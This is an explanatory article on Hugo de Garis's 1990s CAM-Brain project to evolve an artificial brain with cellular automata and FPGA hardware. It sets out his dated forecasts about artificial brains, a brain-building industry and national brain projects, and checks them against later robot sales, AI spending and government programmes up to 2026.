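# Hugo de Garis's predictions about artificial brains and how they fared

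## How de Garis planned to evolve a brain, and what he forecast

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence. Through the 1990s he tried to build an artificial brain by simulated evolution, and he made numerical, dated predictions about what would follow. He earned degrees in mathematics and physics, worked in the computer industry for some years, and then took a doctorate at the University of Brussels with a thesis on evolved neural networks, dated January 1992. From 1993 to early 2000 he headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. There he ran the CAM-Brain Project, which aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He then moved to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. After that he worked at Utah State University until 2006, and then at the universities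 of Wuhan and Xiamen in China. He retired in 2010.

De Garis extrapolated most of his forecasts from a single technique. Judging them requires knowing roughly how it worked and how much of the job people still had to do.

### From sixteen neurons to evolvable hardware

An artificial neuron is a simple computing unit loosely modelled on a brain cell. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the products and, if the sum exceeds a threshold, sends a signal onward, as de Garis and Michael Korkin explain in *An artificial brain* (2001). Korkin was the engineer whose company, Genobyte, built the project's hardware. As in biology, an axon carries signals away from a neuron, a dendrite brings them in, and a synapse is the junction between the two. A network's behaviour depends on its connections and their weights.

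A genetic algorithm finds good weights without calculating them. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a book mainly about a conflict he expected over superintelligent machines, explains the procedure with the networks from his thesis. These had at most 16 neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, so a network had up to 256 weights. With eight binary digits per weight, a string of up to 2,048 digits, which de Garis called a chromosome, specifies the whole network. The algorithm starts with, say, a hundred random strings, builds a network from each, and has each network move a pair of simulated stick legs. The distance walked is the string's score, or "fitness". The algorithm discards the strings that produce poor walkers and makes new strings from the better ones, either by copying a string and flipping a few digits at random (mutation) or by combining a stretch from each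 of two parents (recombination). Most of these changes do harm, but the occasional useful one spreads, and after hundreds of generations the legs walk quite well.

De Garis next worked on a simulated four-legged animal, "Lizzy", with a separate evolved network for each behaviour: walking straight, turning left, turning right, pecking at food, and mating. He called each single-purpose network a module. Other modules detected features of incoming signals, such as their strength or frequency, and still others linked detection to action, so that Lizzy could approach prey and flee from predators. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (December 1995), de Garis wrote that he had succeeded in evolving virtually every network he tried. His confidence about much larger systems came from this early success with networks of sixteen neurons or fewer.

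However, each module he added slowed the simulation of Lizzy on his Mac II, and beyond about a dozen modules it became impractical. He had in mind a robot kitten with about a thousand behaviours.

De Garis saw a solution in the summer of 1992, when an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia told him about the field-programmable gate array (FPGA). This is a chip whose circuits a user can rewire by loading a string of binary digits. He immediately thought of that string as a chromosome. A researcher could load random strings, measure what each resulting circuit did, and breed from the best, all at electronic speed. De Garis named the idea "evolvable hardware" and began to promote it as a research field.

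Because the field was in its infancy, de Garis compromised at first and chose to grow networks inside a cellular automaton in ordinary computer memory. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states. At every tick of a clock, a fixed rule gives each cell its next state, depending on its present state and those of its immediate neighbours, as if the squares of a chessboard changed colour according to the colours around them. He chose this approach for its low cost. The state of one cell fits into one byte, so a good workstation, which could by then have a gigabyte of memory, had room for a billion cells. The bottleneck was speed, as the best machine for the purpose, the CAM-8 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), updated 200 million cells a second.

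### How a network grows

In the first version of the method, a network begins as a short trail, three cells wide. Growth signals travel down the middle of the trail. A signal that reaches the end makes the trail extend, turn or split, depending on the signal's type. Only the sequence of these signals evolves. It is written as a row of integers, called the chromosome. De Garis wrote the automaton's rules by hand. One rule changes a cell from state 1 to state 5 when the cell next to it on the trail is in state 5, which moves a "5" signal one step along.

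The trails act as axons and dendrites, and a synapse forms where an axon runs into a dendrite. After a few hundred ticks, growth stops and signals start to run through the finished network. After crossing a synapse, a signal weakens steadily with distance to the receiving neuron. This distance therefore acts as the connection's weight, so any mutation that alters the layout also alters the weights. The experimenter's program then scores the output against the wanted behaviour, and the sequences that produced the best networks supply the next generation.

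This worked for small tasks in two dimensions. De Garis evolved an oscillator, which took a full day on a workstation. He also evolved a simple "retina" of 16 neurons that measured the velocity of a moving line, but this took even longer.

The difficulty was the number of rules needed to cover every way two trails could collide. Even after de Garis confined growth to a coarse grid to reduce the possibilities, the two-dimensional version took about 11,000 rules. That version could not be used for a brain, because trails on a flat surface cannot pass one another and each neuron stays enclosed by its neighbours. For three dimensions, de Garis had written more than 140,000 rules by December 1995 and more than 160,000 by the following April. Each rule had to hold in 24 orientations, so the machine would have to store nearly four million. (His later accounts put the three-dimensional version at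 about 60,000 rules, without explaining the difference.) With either figure, the rules would not have fit on any chip of the period.

Felix Gers, a German student who joined the group for 1996, came back after two weeks with a much simpler model. He called it CoDi, for "collect and distribute", because dendrites collect signals and axons distribute them. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the one-bit version that went into hardware. Each module grows in a cube of 13,824 cells, 24 on each side. A neuron takes up one cell, and the trails are one cell wide. Growth instructions no longer travel down the trails. Instead, every cell receives six bits at the start, which determine where a trail goes when it reaches that cell. A signal is a single bit, a pulse or no pulse. Incoming pulses add to or subtract from a neuron's running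 count, and the neuron fires when the count passes a threshold.

The simplification made the model small enough for FPGAs. Signals in the older model had ranged from −240 to +240, and the thesis networks that had made de Garis optimistic, which he could not put on a chip, had used eight to ten bits. He and his colleagues conceded that the restriction to one bit might have reduced "evolvability", his word for how readily a type of network evolves to perform a wanted function.

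De Garis needed faster hardware than the CAM-8, on which evolving one CoDi module took up to 60,000 trials, or 69 minutes. At that rate, an "insect-like" brain of ten thousand modules would have taken about 500 days. Genobyte's CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) was meant to evolve a module in about a second.

### The case for evolving what nobody can design

De Garis wanted to evolve a brain because he expected engineers to face systems with too many components for anyone to design, and he considered a brain of a billion neurons to be one of them. A genetic algorithm can work without a design, using only a score for each candidate. As long as the score keeps rising, the complexity inside the candidate doesn't matter. De Garis called this "complexity independence" and the general approach "evolutionary engineering". He acknowledged that the builder ends up with a black box that works for reasons nobody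 knows, a trade-off that he and his colleagues summed up as "superior engineering, but inferior science".

The argument depends heavily on the words "as long as". Nothing guarantees that scores will keep rising as networks grow or tasks become harder, and de Garis himself called the craft a "black art" with no theory to guide it. Another problem is that someone has to define the score. *Hugo de Garis*, an admiring profile from about 2001, objected that the CBM's users had to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs, and that much learning, such as learning to deal with other minds, does not come in that form.

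The plan also required a great deal of human work. Evolution would produce the inside of each module, but a person had to think up the module's task and target output. In 1995 de Garis still hoped that the connections between modules might evolve too, but in the later plan human "brain architects" specified them. Allowing half an hour of thought per module, de Garis and colleagues estimated that 32,000 modules would occupy four engineers for two years. A billion-neuron brain, with a million modules of roughly 1,000 neurons each, would occupy 120 engineers for the same period. In December 1995 six people at ATR were working on the project.

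De Garis based the date of 2001 on a calculation about machine speed. He estimated that ten CAM-8 machines could evolve a million neurons in nearly five months. He assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years, so each would improve 16-fold over eight years, for a combined gain of 256-fold. Ten machines could then evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion in about 19 months, and a hundred machines could evolve a billion in two months. But at most six years remained before the deadline, which gives a gain of only 64-fold at his own rate of doubling. At that speed, a billion neurons would take ten machines more than six years and a hundred machines nearly eight months.

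De Garis's larger assumption was that evolving a billion neurons would take one hundred generations, the same number as evolving four. His calculation therefore covers the time needed to run the trials but not any increase in the difficulty of the search. He did call his figures lower bounds, since they omitted human thinking time and the stepwise addition of new behaviours. He also thought the goal would probably require a new machine built from nano-scale electronics.

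### The dated forecasts

Before he had a project to build a large neural network, de Garis predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay dated May 1989, that brain-like computers with millions or billions of neurons would arrive within one to two human generations. The project's dates were much tighter. *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001* (de Garis, 1995) divided the work of reaching a billion neurons into stages. The abstract of his 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, included a schedule for the robot kitten, and Bashor (1999) reported a later schedule in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*.

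De Garis made some of these statements more firmly than others. Some were targets for his own group or unconditional predictions about the world. Others depended on the first brain working, or on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. On a web page that Leitl copied in January 1997, de Garis called his national "J-Brain" project for Japan only an ambition.

Each forecast should be judged separately on its date, quantity, method and general direction. For instance, a billion artificial neurons might be built later than forecast, which is an error of date, or by some method other than evolution, which is an error of method. In the table, "firm" means that de Garis attached no explicit condition to the forecast, and "artilects" is his word for machines vastly more intelligent than people.

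| Kind | Forecast | Stated | Due | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Brain-like computers with millions, if not billions, of neurons | May 1989, de Garis | Within one to two generations | None; "likely" |
| Firm | An evolved brain of a billion neurons | From 1993, de Garis and colleagues | 2001 | None at first; by 1995, probably nano-scale electronics |
| Firm | CBM, robot kitten and a 10,000-module brain design all complete | 1997, de Garis | End of 1997 | None |
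| Firm | Evolved modules at work in the kitten | 1997, de Garis | 1998 | None |
| Firm | Brain building among the world's top industries | December 1995, de Garis | About 2015 | None |
| Firm | A trillion-dollar industry in brain-like computers | 1997, de Garis | About 2017 | None here; a similar forecast in December 1998 required sufficient evolvability |
| Firm | Artificial brains in homes, cleaning, minding children and talking with people | 2001, de Garis | About 2021 | None; "highly likely" |
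| Firm | No artilects for at least 30 to 40 years | 2001, de Garis | Not before 2031–2041 | None |
| Conditional | Evolved networks of a thousand neurons, then a million | 1995, de Garis | About 1996, then 2000 | "May be technically feasible" with the fastest automata machines |
| Conditional | A kitten under the control of a brain of 40 million neurons | January 1999, Bashor | About 2001 | If all went to plan |
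| Conditional | A kitten under the control of a brain of 75 million neurons | 2000–2001, de Garis and Korkin | About two years later | A design team of 16 |
| Conditional | An established research field of brain building | 2001, de Garis | 2005 | Proof of concept within a year or so |
| Conditional | Large national brain-building organisations | 2000–2001, de Garis and Korkin | Within 5 to 10 years | Success of the first brain |
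| Conditional | Storage of one bit per atom | 2001, de Garis | About 2020 | Continuation of Moore's law |
| Conditional | A serious attempt at "real AI" | About 2001, *Hugo de Garis* | After about 2020 | Brain scanning and molecular-scale circuits |
| Hope | A Japanese national project to build a brain of ten million modules | 1997, de Garis | 2000–2005 | A national commitment and 2,000 engineers |

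## A billion evolved neurons by 2001, and the robot kitten

De Garis's calculation behind the 2001 deadline started from timings on a workstation. Growing a flat network of four neurons took 3.4 minutes and running signals through it took 3.2, so scoring one candidate took 6.6 minutes. A full run of a hundred generations, with ten candidates in each, required a thousand trials, or 4.6 days.

He estimated everything else. The four neurons occupied a square of 10,000 cells, which a CAM-8 could update in 50 microseconds. He allowed 1,000 updates for growth and signalling, so a trial would take 50 milliseconds and a full run 50 seconds. For three dimensions, he assumed about 40 neurons in a cube of a million cells. He then multiplied by the number of neurons and divided by the expected 256-fold gain.

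| Neurons | Machine | Time for a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Workstation | 4.6 days |
| 4 | One CAM-8 | 50 seconds |
| 40 | Ten CAM-8s | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | Ten CAM-8s | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | Ten CAM-8s | Nearly 5 months |
| 1 million | Ten "CAM-2001s" | 13.6 hours |
| 1 billion | Ten "CAM-2001s" | 19 months |

The 1,000 ticks, like the hundred generations, stay the same throughout the calculation. That is reasonable if the billion neurons are 25 million separate networks of 40, since each search is equally hard. But de Garis wrote of evolving the connections between a billion neurons, and his figures cannot describe a single network of that size. At 25,000 cells per neuron, it would fill a cube about 29,000 cells on a side, and a signal that advances one cell per tick could not cross it in 1,000 ticks. The calculation therefore works only for a collection of small modules, and it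 omits the work of joining them into a brain.

Workstations also had too little memory. At 25,000 cells per neuron, a billion neurons need 25 trillion cells, or 25,000 gigabytes at one byte per cell. A good workstation in 1995 had one gigabyte, and a 16-fold gain in memory density would have raised that to 16 gigabytes.

### The machine that Genobyte built

The simpler CoDi model and the CAM-Brain Machine solved the problem of speed. De Garis had allowed a thousand trials per module, but real modules needed far more, and by December 1998 he and his colleagues were planning on up to 60,000. Even so, De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001), in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, put the time for a complete run on the finished hardware at a few seconds. At that rate one CBM could have evolved a million modules, enough for a billion neurons, in weeks, so a lack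 of machine time was not why the project missed its target.

Genobyte delivered the first CBM to ATR in May 1999. Its 72 FPGAs together formed the cube of cells for a single module of up to 1,152 neurons, so the hardware could run only one module at a time. A memory of 1.18 gigabytes held the layouts of up to 32,768 modules. The machine was to run them in rotation, loading the next module while the current one ran and storing each module's output as input for others. The figure of 37.7 million neurons comes from multiplying 32,768 modules by 1,152 neurons. De Garis later doubled the number of modules to about 64,000, which gave roughly 75 million neurons.

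A full brain would probably have been too slow for a robot by the group's own standard. De Garis and colleagues wanted each module to get 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks a second. With all 32,768 modules loaded, each would have received about 288 ticks a second, and with 64,000, about 150. At its top speed, the machine could have met the minimum for about 22,000 modules.

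By then the group had given up its goal of a billion neurons for the time being, though de Garis and colleagues wrote in December 1998 that it was "still reachable if we really want".

### What a single module could do

Before the machine arrived, the group tested the one-bit model in software. In the table, a pulse is an output of 1, and each result comes from the best module in its run.

| Module | Task | Result |
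|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Fire when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 outputs correct |
| Timer | Off for 30 ticks, on for 20, off for 20 | All 70 outputs correct |
| Longer timer | Five alternating periods over 110 ticks | 104 outputs correct; weighted score 95.7% |
| Switchable module | Fire often with a switch off, rarely with it on | 42 more pulses in 90 ticks with the switch off |
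| Wave detector | Tell a 6-tick square wave from a 10-tick one | 48 more pulses for the 6-tick wave |
| Line-motion detector | Tell a moving line from random dots | 35 more pulses for the line |

Timing caused most of the errors in the first and third tests. The exclusive-or module lost 16 points, 15 of them because a signal needs seven or eight ticks to travel from input to output. The module reached that score after about 20 generations. The timer took about 150 generations at first, and about 50 after the group packed more neurons into the space.

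These results show that a genetic algorithm could find working circuits in strings of some 90,000 bits, which was not obvious beforehand. De Garis and colleagues suggested that the search found a working circuit quickly because so many different circuits would work. The tasks were small, however, since exclusive-or is a standard logic gate and a timer could be built from a few dozen gates.

De Garis and colleagues called the line-motion detector "quite an achievement" and named it after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to lines at particular orientations. The test was much easier than the name suggests. On a grid of 12 by 12 inputs, a horizontal line moved down one row per tick. In the comparison case, 12 randomly chosen inputs fired at each tick. A module could pass by distinguishing an orderly pattern from a random one, and nobody reported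 whether it would have ignored a vertical line or one that moved upward.

When de Garis and Korkin evolved a module to trace an arbitrary curve, its output followed the target fairly well for a while and then drifted away. Any longer robot movement would therefore need several modules, each producing one slice of time. De Garis had already warned that one-bit signals might make modules harder to evolve, but he and Korkin now judged the loss tolerable for most purposes. In 2001, de Garis and colleagues published the first experiments on the CBM itself, which still concerned single modules. They said these had to work adequately before anyone could build a brain from many of them.

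### Three ways of counting neurons

The project's publicity used the word "brain" for three different quantities.

One figure was the number of neurons that a program had laid out in a grid. In 1995 de Garis wrote software in which a single seed cell spread through the memory of the CAM-8 and deposited neurons as it went. About 25,000 neurons filled a two-square-metre poster. By April 1996 he had an eight-square-metre poster showing 100,000 neurons with their axons and dendrites, and he expected a million within a year. In the abstract of his 1997 talk, he said the group's neural circuits had 10 million neurons. He mentioned no task that any of these large networks performed, though his 1995 paper had already referred to "today's 100,000-neuron artificial brain".

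Another was the capacity of the CBM's memory, which is the quantity behind an entry in the 2001 Guinness book of records. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a magazine article about Korkin's company, cites the entry and gives the machine 74.5 million neurons and the title of the world's most complex artificial brain. To fill that memory with useful circuits, people would have had to specify and evolve some 64,000 modules.

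The forecast depends on the number of neurons evolved to work together, which stayed very small. The largest published combination of CAM-Brain modules seems to be the one in *Robot Action Selection for Higher Behaviors with CAM-Brain Modules* (2001), by Kim and Cho of Yonsei University in Seoul. They gave a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot, four behaviours. They evolved two, avoiding obstacles and following light, and wrote the other two, going straight and recharging the battery, as ordinary programs. A separate mechanism, also designed by hand, chose one behaviour at each step. The robot kept going for 4,690 steps and recharged 13 times.

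De Garis had more than two evolved modules running before the project began. His simulated animal, Lizzy, had about a dozen, with fewer than 200 neurons in all.

### The robot kitten

De Garis chose a kitten partly to attract attention and money. People would not need a doctorate to see that a brain controlled the robot, and he hoped that press coverage would keep the work funded after 2001. He told Bashor in January 1999 that he would consider it a success if the kitten amused an average person for half an hour.

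"Robokoneko" (Japanese for "robot child cat") was to have a body about 25 centimetres long with 23 motors: 14 in the legs, three in the neck, two each in the torso and tail, one for the mouth and one for the camera's zoom. A camera, microphones and touch sensors would send data by radio to the CBM, which was far too large for the robot to carry.

Evolving movements on a real robot was impractical. Sean McLennan explained why in *Building Artificial Brains* (1999), a paper for "AI Hope and Hype", a course taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each module needed far too many trials, and a person watching the robot could not see the improvement of about 1% between generations. According to McLennan, the group turned to Working Model 3D, a commercial program that simulates machines and the forces on them, but the full model of the kitten ran too slowly there as well. The group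 then made a cruder model out of blocks and started the search from movements that people had roughed out by hand. It planned to refine the results on the full model and finally on a real robot.

In March 1999 the work was still at the block stage, with six movements: walk, veer left, bow, arch back, stretch and "breast stroke". There was no physical kitten because the group did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars on one until it knew that evolved motion control would work.

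About two years later, Korkin showed a reporter a simulated cat that walked, jumped and pranced on his laptop. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* credited the movements to the CBM's neural network. But Korkin said the team treated the sequence of motor actions as the chromosome, which means that the genetic algorithm was varying the movements themselves. This fits de Garis and Korkin's plan to evolve movements in the simulator first and then evolve modules that reproduced them, so the cat is evidence for the first step but not for a brain.

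Meanwhile the kitten's due date slipped from the end of 1997. In a schedule that circulated that December as *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, the kitten was due in April 1999. A year later de Garis and his colleagues promised its brain for 1999, and in 2000 he and Korkin wrote that it should be running around the laboratory "in about 2 years".

De Garis and Korkin asked for 16 people to specify 64,000 modules in two years. That was twice as many people as the group's 1998 estimate implied, although both estimates were based on half an hour per module. Neither included time for second attempts at modules that failed to evolve.

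No physical Robokoneko seems to have been built. The project left behind a mechanical design, a simulated cat, four CBMs and a collection of single modules.

Other groups did build four-legged robots. Sony began selling Aibo, a robot dog, in 1999, and Boston Dynamics has sold Spot, which climbs stairs and crosses rough ground, since 2020. Engineers now commonly develop walking controllers in simulation before moving them to the robot, as de Garis's group intended to do. They usually train one network by trial and error with gradient-based methods, or calculate the motion from a physical model, instead of evolving thousands of separate modules as the group planned for the kitten.

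### Why the work stopped

De Garis blamed money and people in an account that Broderick (2002) reposted to a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Starlab bought a CBM for half a million dollars in early 2000 and took delivery that summer. The building had poor air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. The machine worked well after a move to better premises, but de Garis believed that Starlab's chief executive had by then concluded it was a dud.

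Starlab did not pay the full price for the machine. According to de Garis, his hardware colleague, who could update the machine over the internet, then switched it off remotely. De Garis left for his summer conferences in 2001 expecting a loan to settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt. He had seen the machine run for about a month, and he thought that without these troubles an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002".

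This is one side of a bitter quarrel, and de Garis had also put $100,000 of his own money into Starlab. If accurate, it explains why experiments in Brussels ended, but not why the forecast was missed. ATR had received its own CBM a year before Starlab did, and research with the machine had begun in December 1999. By mid-2001 the target had already fallen from a billion neurons to 75 million, and the published experiments had not gone beyond single modules.

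Other researchers' doubts bear more directly on whether the plan could have worked. McLennan, who was sympathetic and thought the kitten might well be ready by 2001, saw a contradiction in the plan. The group held that a module of a thousand neurons was beyond human design, yet it expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules, which he judged to be several orders of magnitude harder. Kim and Cho, who worked with the CAM-Brain model directly, reported that a controller made of one module had difficulty with complex behaviour and that evolving higher behaviours directly was hard, so they fell back on programmed parts and a hand-designed selector. The unnamed sceptics in Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999) objected that neural models of the day were too small to reveal much about cognition. That objection concerns science more than engineering,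 and it would not have ruled out a working kitten.

The CBM depended on a family of Xilinx chips that accepted random configurations without damage and could be changed a few bits at a time. Xilinx had stopped making them by 2000, and de Garis and Korkin found the replacement less suitable, so Starlab could not simply have ordered a larger copy of the machine even if it had stayed solvent.

By the summer of 2002 de Garis, now in Utah, had lost interest in evolution. He predicted that quantum computers would make evolutionary computation largely obsolete because they could score every possible chromosome at once. But reading out a quantum computer gives only one answer, and when a search has no structure to exploit, even the best possible quantum method needs about the square root of the number of trials a classical search would. He soon returned to genetic algorithms.

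### The China-Brain Project

His last attempt began in 2008 at Xiamen University. An early announcement described a four-year grant of 3 million RMB for a brain of about 15,000 modules. By October the plan had grown to 10.5 million RMB, about 20 people and 10,000 to 50,000 modules, according to *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months.

The new modules were larger and had a clearer use. Each took a colour image of 60 by 60 pixels, which requires 10,800 input neurons, and the genetic algorithm varied both the weights and which neurons to connect. To evolve a detector for one person's face, the team used three photographs of that person and three each of two others. The detector then responded strongly to the remaining photographs of the same person. A shoe detector rejected faces in about 95% of cases. The face test was very small, with five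 photographs each of six people, and shoes are easy to tell from faces.

The team no longer tried to evolve movement. It bought a two-legged NAO robot, which costs about $20,000 and has 25 motors, and chose the maker's motion software. This was a considerable retreat, because the kitten's main purpose had been to show evolved control of a body. Human architects still had to design the connections between modules. The team had not yet built its first "micro-brain" of about a dozen modules, the size of Lizzy's nervous system some 17 years earlier.

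De Garis and colleagues hoped to have tens of thousands of modules by the end of 2011. He retired in 2010, and there appears to be no later report of a finished brain on that scale.

### When a billion neurons arrived

In 2009 IBM researchers simulated 1.6 billion neurons on a supercomputer, with connections patterned on the anatomy of a cat's cortex, but the simulation ran much slower than real time. In 2018 the University of Manchester switched on the full version of SpiNNaker, a machine with a million processor cores designed to model up to a billion neurons in real time. Intel's Hala Point followed in April 2024, with a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion neurons on 960 chips.

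The last two are neuromorphic computers, meaning that their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, much as the CBM's did. Their neuron counts are capacities, like the CBM's 75 million, and not necessarily the size of any single network trained on them. De Garis was eight years early on quantity counting from the IBM simulation, or 23 counting from Hala Point. He was wrong about the method in either case, because IBM's researchers set the connections from anatomical data, and people who use the neuromorphic machines generally specify or train their networks rather than evolving them module by module.

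## A brain-building industry by the 2010s

De Garis saw the robot kitten as the start of an industry. In December 1998, he and his colleagues wrote that if artificial brains worked reasonably well in robot pets or simple household cleaners, a new kind of computer business would follow. Between 1995 and 2001, he predicted at least four times how large that business would be and by when. He also hoped governments would pay for much larger brains through national projects on the scale of a space programme.

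### What he expected people to buy

In December 1995 de Garis expected the "brain builder industry" to rank with oil, cars and construction within twenty years. By this he meant intelligent robots "etc.", and his main example was a cleaning robot with an artificial brain, which he thought every household would want. Three years later he and his colleagues wrote that the industry might be worth a trillion euros a year in twenty years, but only if machines such as the CBM provided enough evolvability. Around 2000 de Garis and Korkin suggested that brain-based computing might become a trillion-dollar market "within 10 years or so". In *The Artilect War* (2001), de Garis put the trillion-dollar market twenty years away, and he didn't explain the difference in either text.

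The book gives the most detail about products. De Garis predicted that in about a decade, millions of people would own robots that cleaned, taught, minded children or kept them company, and that talked quite well. Owners would scrap them every few years for more intelligent models, as people had done with personal computers. He named the main types. "Talkies" were conversational computers, which he expected to be in great demand among people who lived alone. "Homebots" would start with vacuuming and sweeping and eventually become a major household purchase, like a car. "Teacherbots" would adapt lessons to each student. He expected the industry to be established by 2010 and thriving by 2020.

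By 2008 de Garis had stopped giving a date. He wrote that brain building would become the world's largest industry "in time", after neuroscientists had used molecular-scale tools to learn how the brain works. Only his earlier forecasts can therefore be checked against the dates he gave.

### Sales at the due dates

The trillion-dollar market predicted in "10 years or so" should have existed by about 2010. That year, buyers spent $0.5 billion on robots for personal and domestic use, according to Tobe's *IFR says robots did well in 2010* (2011). Companies and governments spent $3.1 billion on other service robots, which work outside factory production, and sales of industrial robots came to $5.7 billion. The total was $9.3 billion, less than 1% of a trillion dollars.

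The deadline for de Garis's prediction about talking household robots came a year later. *2011 Industrial & Service Robotics Statistics* (Tobe, 2012) put sales of personal and domestic robots at 2.5 million for 2011, so he was right that people would buy them by the million. But these were mostly toys and robot vacuums, at an average of about $250 each, and the vacuums could not hold a conversation. The talking machines arrived as separate products that could not clean floors. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on a phone in October 2011, and Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions, in late 2014.

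De Garis's predicted industry was to be comparable with oil by 2015. The world used about 95 million barrels of oil a day that year at a little over $50 a barrel, or roughly $1.8 trillion in all. Home robots brought in $2.2 billion and professional service robots $4.6 billion, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Service Robotics* (2016). Industrial robots were worth $32 billion in 2014, according to Robohub's *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018*, though two-thirds of that paid for installation, software and other engineering. Together these sums come to about 2% of the oil total. The market research firm IDC estimated worldwide sales of AI systems at about $8 billion for 2016, also far below oil.

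De Garis's trillion-euro forecast was for 2018. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) puts that year's sales of personal and domestic robots at 16.3 million units, worth $3.66 billion. A trillion euros was more than 300 times as much. About 11.6 million of the robots were vacuum and floor cleaners, and cleaning robots made up 67% of the sales value, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Market for Professional and Domestic Service Robots Booms in 2018*. Their makers had programmed them to steer around obstacles or map a room, and at roughly $200 each they cost far less than a household's second car. Strictly speaking, this forecast lapsed because it depended on evolvability that never materialised, whereas the 1995 forecast had no such condition and failed.

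The two products that de Garis and his colleagues had thought would start the industry did not become large businesses either. Sony stopped making its robot dog Aibo in 2006 after selling about 150,000, and released a new version in 2018. iRobot, which introduced the Roomba vacuum in 2002, had sales of about $1.6 billion in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

Large sales came later, and mostly from computing in data centres. Nvidia makes the chips that train and run many of the largest neural networks. Its reported data-centre sales, which at first included a good deal of other scientific and office computing, show when demand took off:

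| Year to the end of January | Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.34 billion |
| 2019 | $2.9 billion |
| 2022 | $10.6 billion |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion |

All of de Garis's dates for a trillion-dollar industry, from about 2010 to about 2021, fell before the steepest part of this rise.

### Sales, investment and valuations in 2026

By 2026 AI was a very large business, but the best-known figures are for investment in AI and the stock market value of AI companies. De Garis forecast a trillion dollars in annual sales, which those figures cannot confirm.

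OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported annualized sales of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its competitor Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company they exceed actual sales over the past twelve months. Nvidia's $193.7 billion is a true annual figure, but adding it to the others would count some money twice, because AI developers rent computing from cloud companies, which buy Nvidia's chips.

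The broadest estimates do pass a trillion dollars. Gartner, another market research firm, forecast in September 2025 that spending on AI would reach nearly $1.5 trillion that year. However, that total included almost $300 billion for smartphones with AI functions, and Gartner listed AI chips separately from AI servers, which contain such chips. By this generous count, spending reached a trillion dollars between 4 and 15 years after de Garis's various dates, but spending on AI software and services alone had not reached that level by early 2026.

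Investment was far larger than the AI developers' own sales. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast combined capital spending of roughly $500 billion for the year, most of it for data centres and their equipment. These companies were building for expected demand, and their spending becomes another company's sales only when they pay a supplier such as Nvidia.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, based on a first-day closing price of $97.17 a share, and that figure resembles de Garis's trillion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).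 The $81 billion is investment, while the $1.75 trillion is investors' valuation of all the profits they expect Anthropic to make, which is a poor measure of how much customers spend on AI in a year.

### The national brain projects

De Garis hoped for national brain-building projects in Japan, America, Europe and China, which he called the J-, A-, E- and C-Brain Projects. In about 2000, he and Korkin expected such organisations to exist within five to ten years if their first brain succeeded. They compared this growth to that of American rocketry, from Robert Goddard's two-metre rockets in the 1920s to NASA with its tens of thousands of engineers. Their brain never succeeded, but all four sponsors still began large brain projects, several years after the dates de Garis had given.

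| Project | Dates | Budget | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013–2023 | About €600 million, two-thirds of it from the EU | At first, to simulate the human brain; later, shared data and computing tools for brain research |
| BRAIN Initiative (US) | Announced 2013 | About $100 million in the first year; $680 million from the National Institutes of Health in 2023 | Tools to record, map and alter the activity of brain circuits |
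| Brain/MINDS (Japan) | 2014–2024 | About 3 billion yen in the first year | To map the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, and to study brain disease |
| China Brain Project (Chinese state) | In the national plan from 2016; main funding from 2021 | About 5 billion yuan planned for 2021–2025 | The neural basis of cognition, brain disease, and computing inspired by the brain |

The American and Japanese projects studied brains without trying to build them. The Human Brain Project came closest to what de Garis had in mind. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had spoken of simulating a human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and management, and its leaders later dropped whole-brain simulation as the central goal. The project still funded brain-like computers, including Manchester's SpiNNaker. The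 three parts of China's state project are basic neuroscience, medicine and brain-inspired computing. It has no connection with de Garis's own "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen, whose first grant was less than a thousandth of the state project's planned budget.

None of the four projects approached the scale of NASA. Even in 2023, the National Institutes of Health's spending on the BRAIN Initiative was less than 3% of NASA's budget. Governments in all four places came to see the brain as a subject for a national project, as de Garis had hoped, but they mainly wanted to understand it and treat its diseases.

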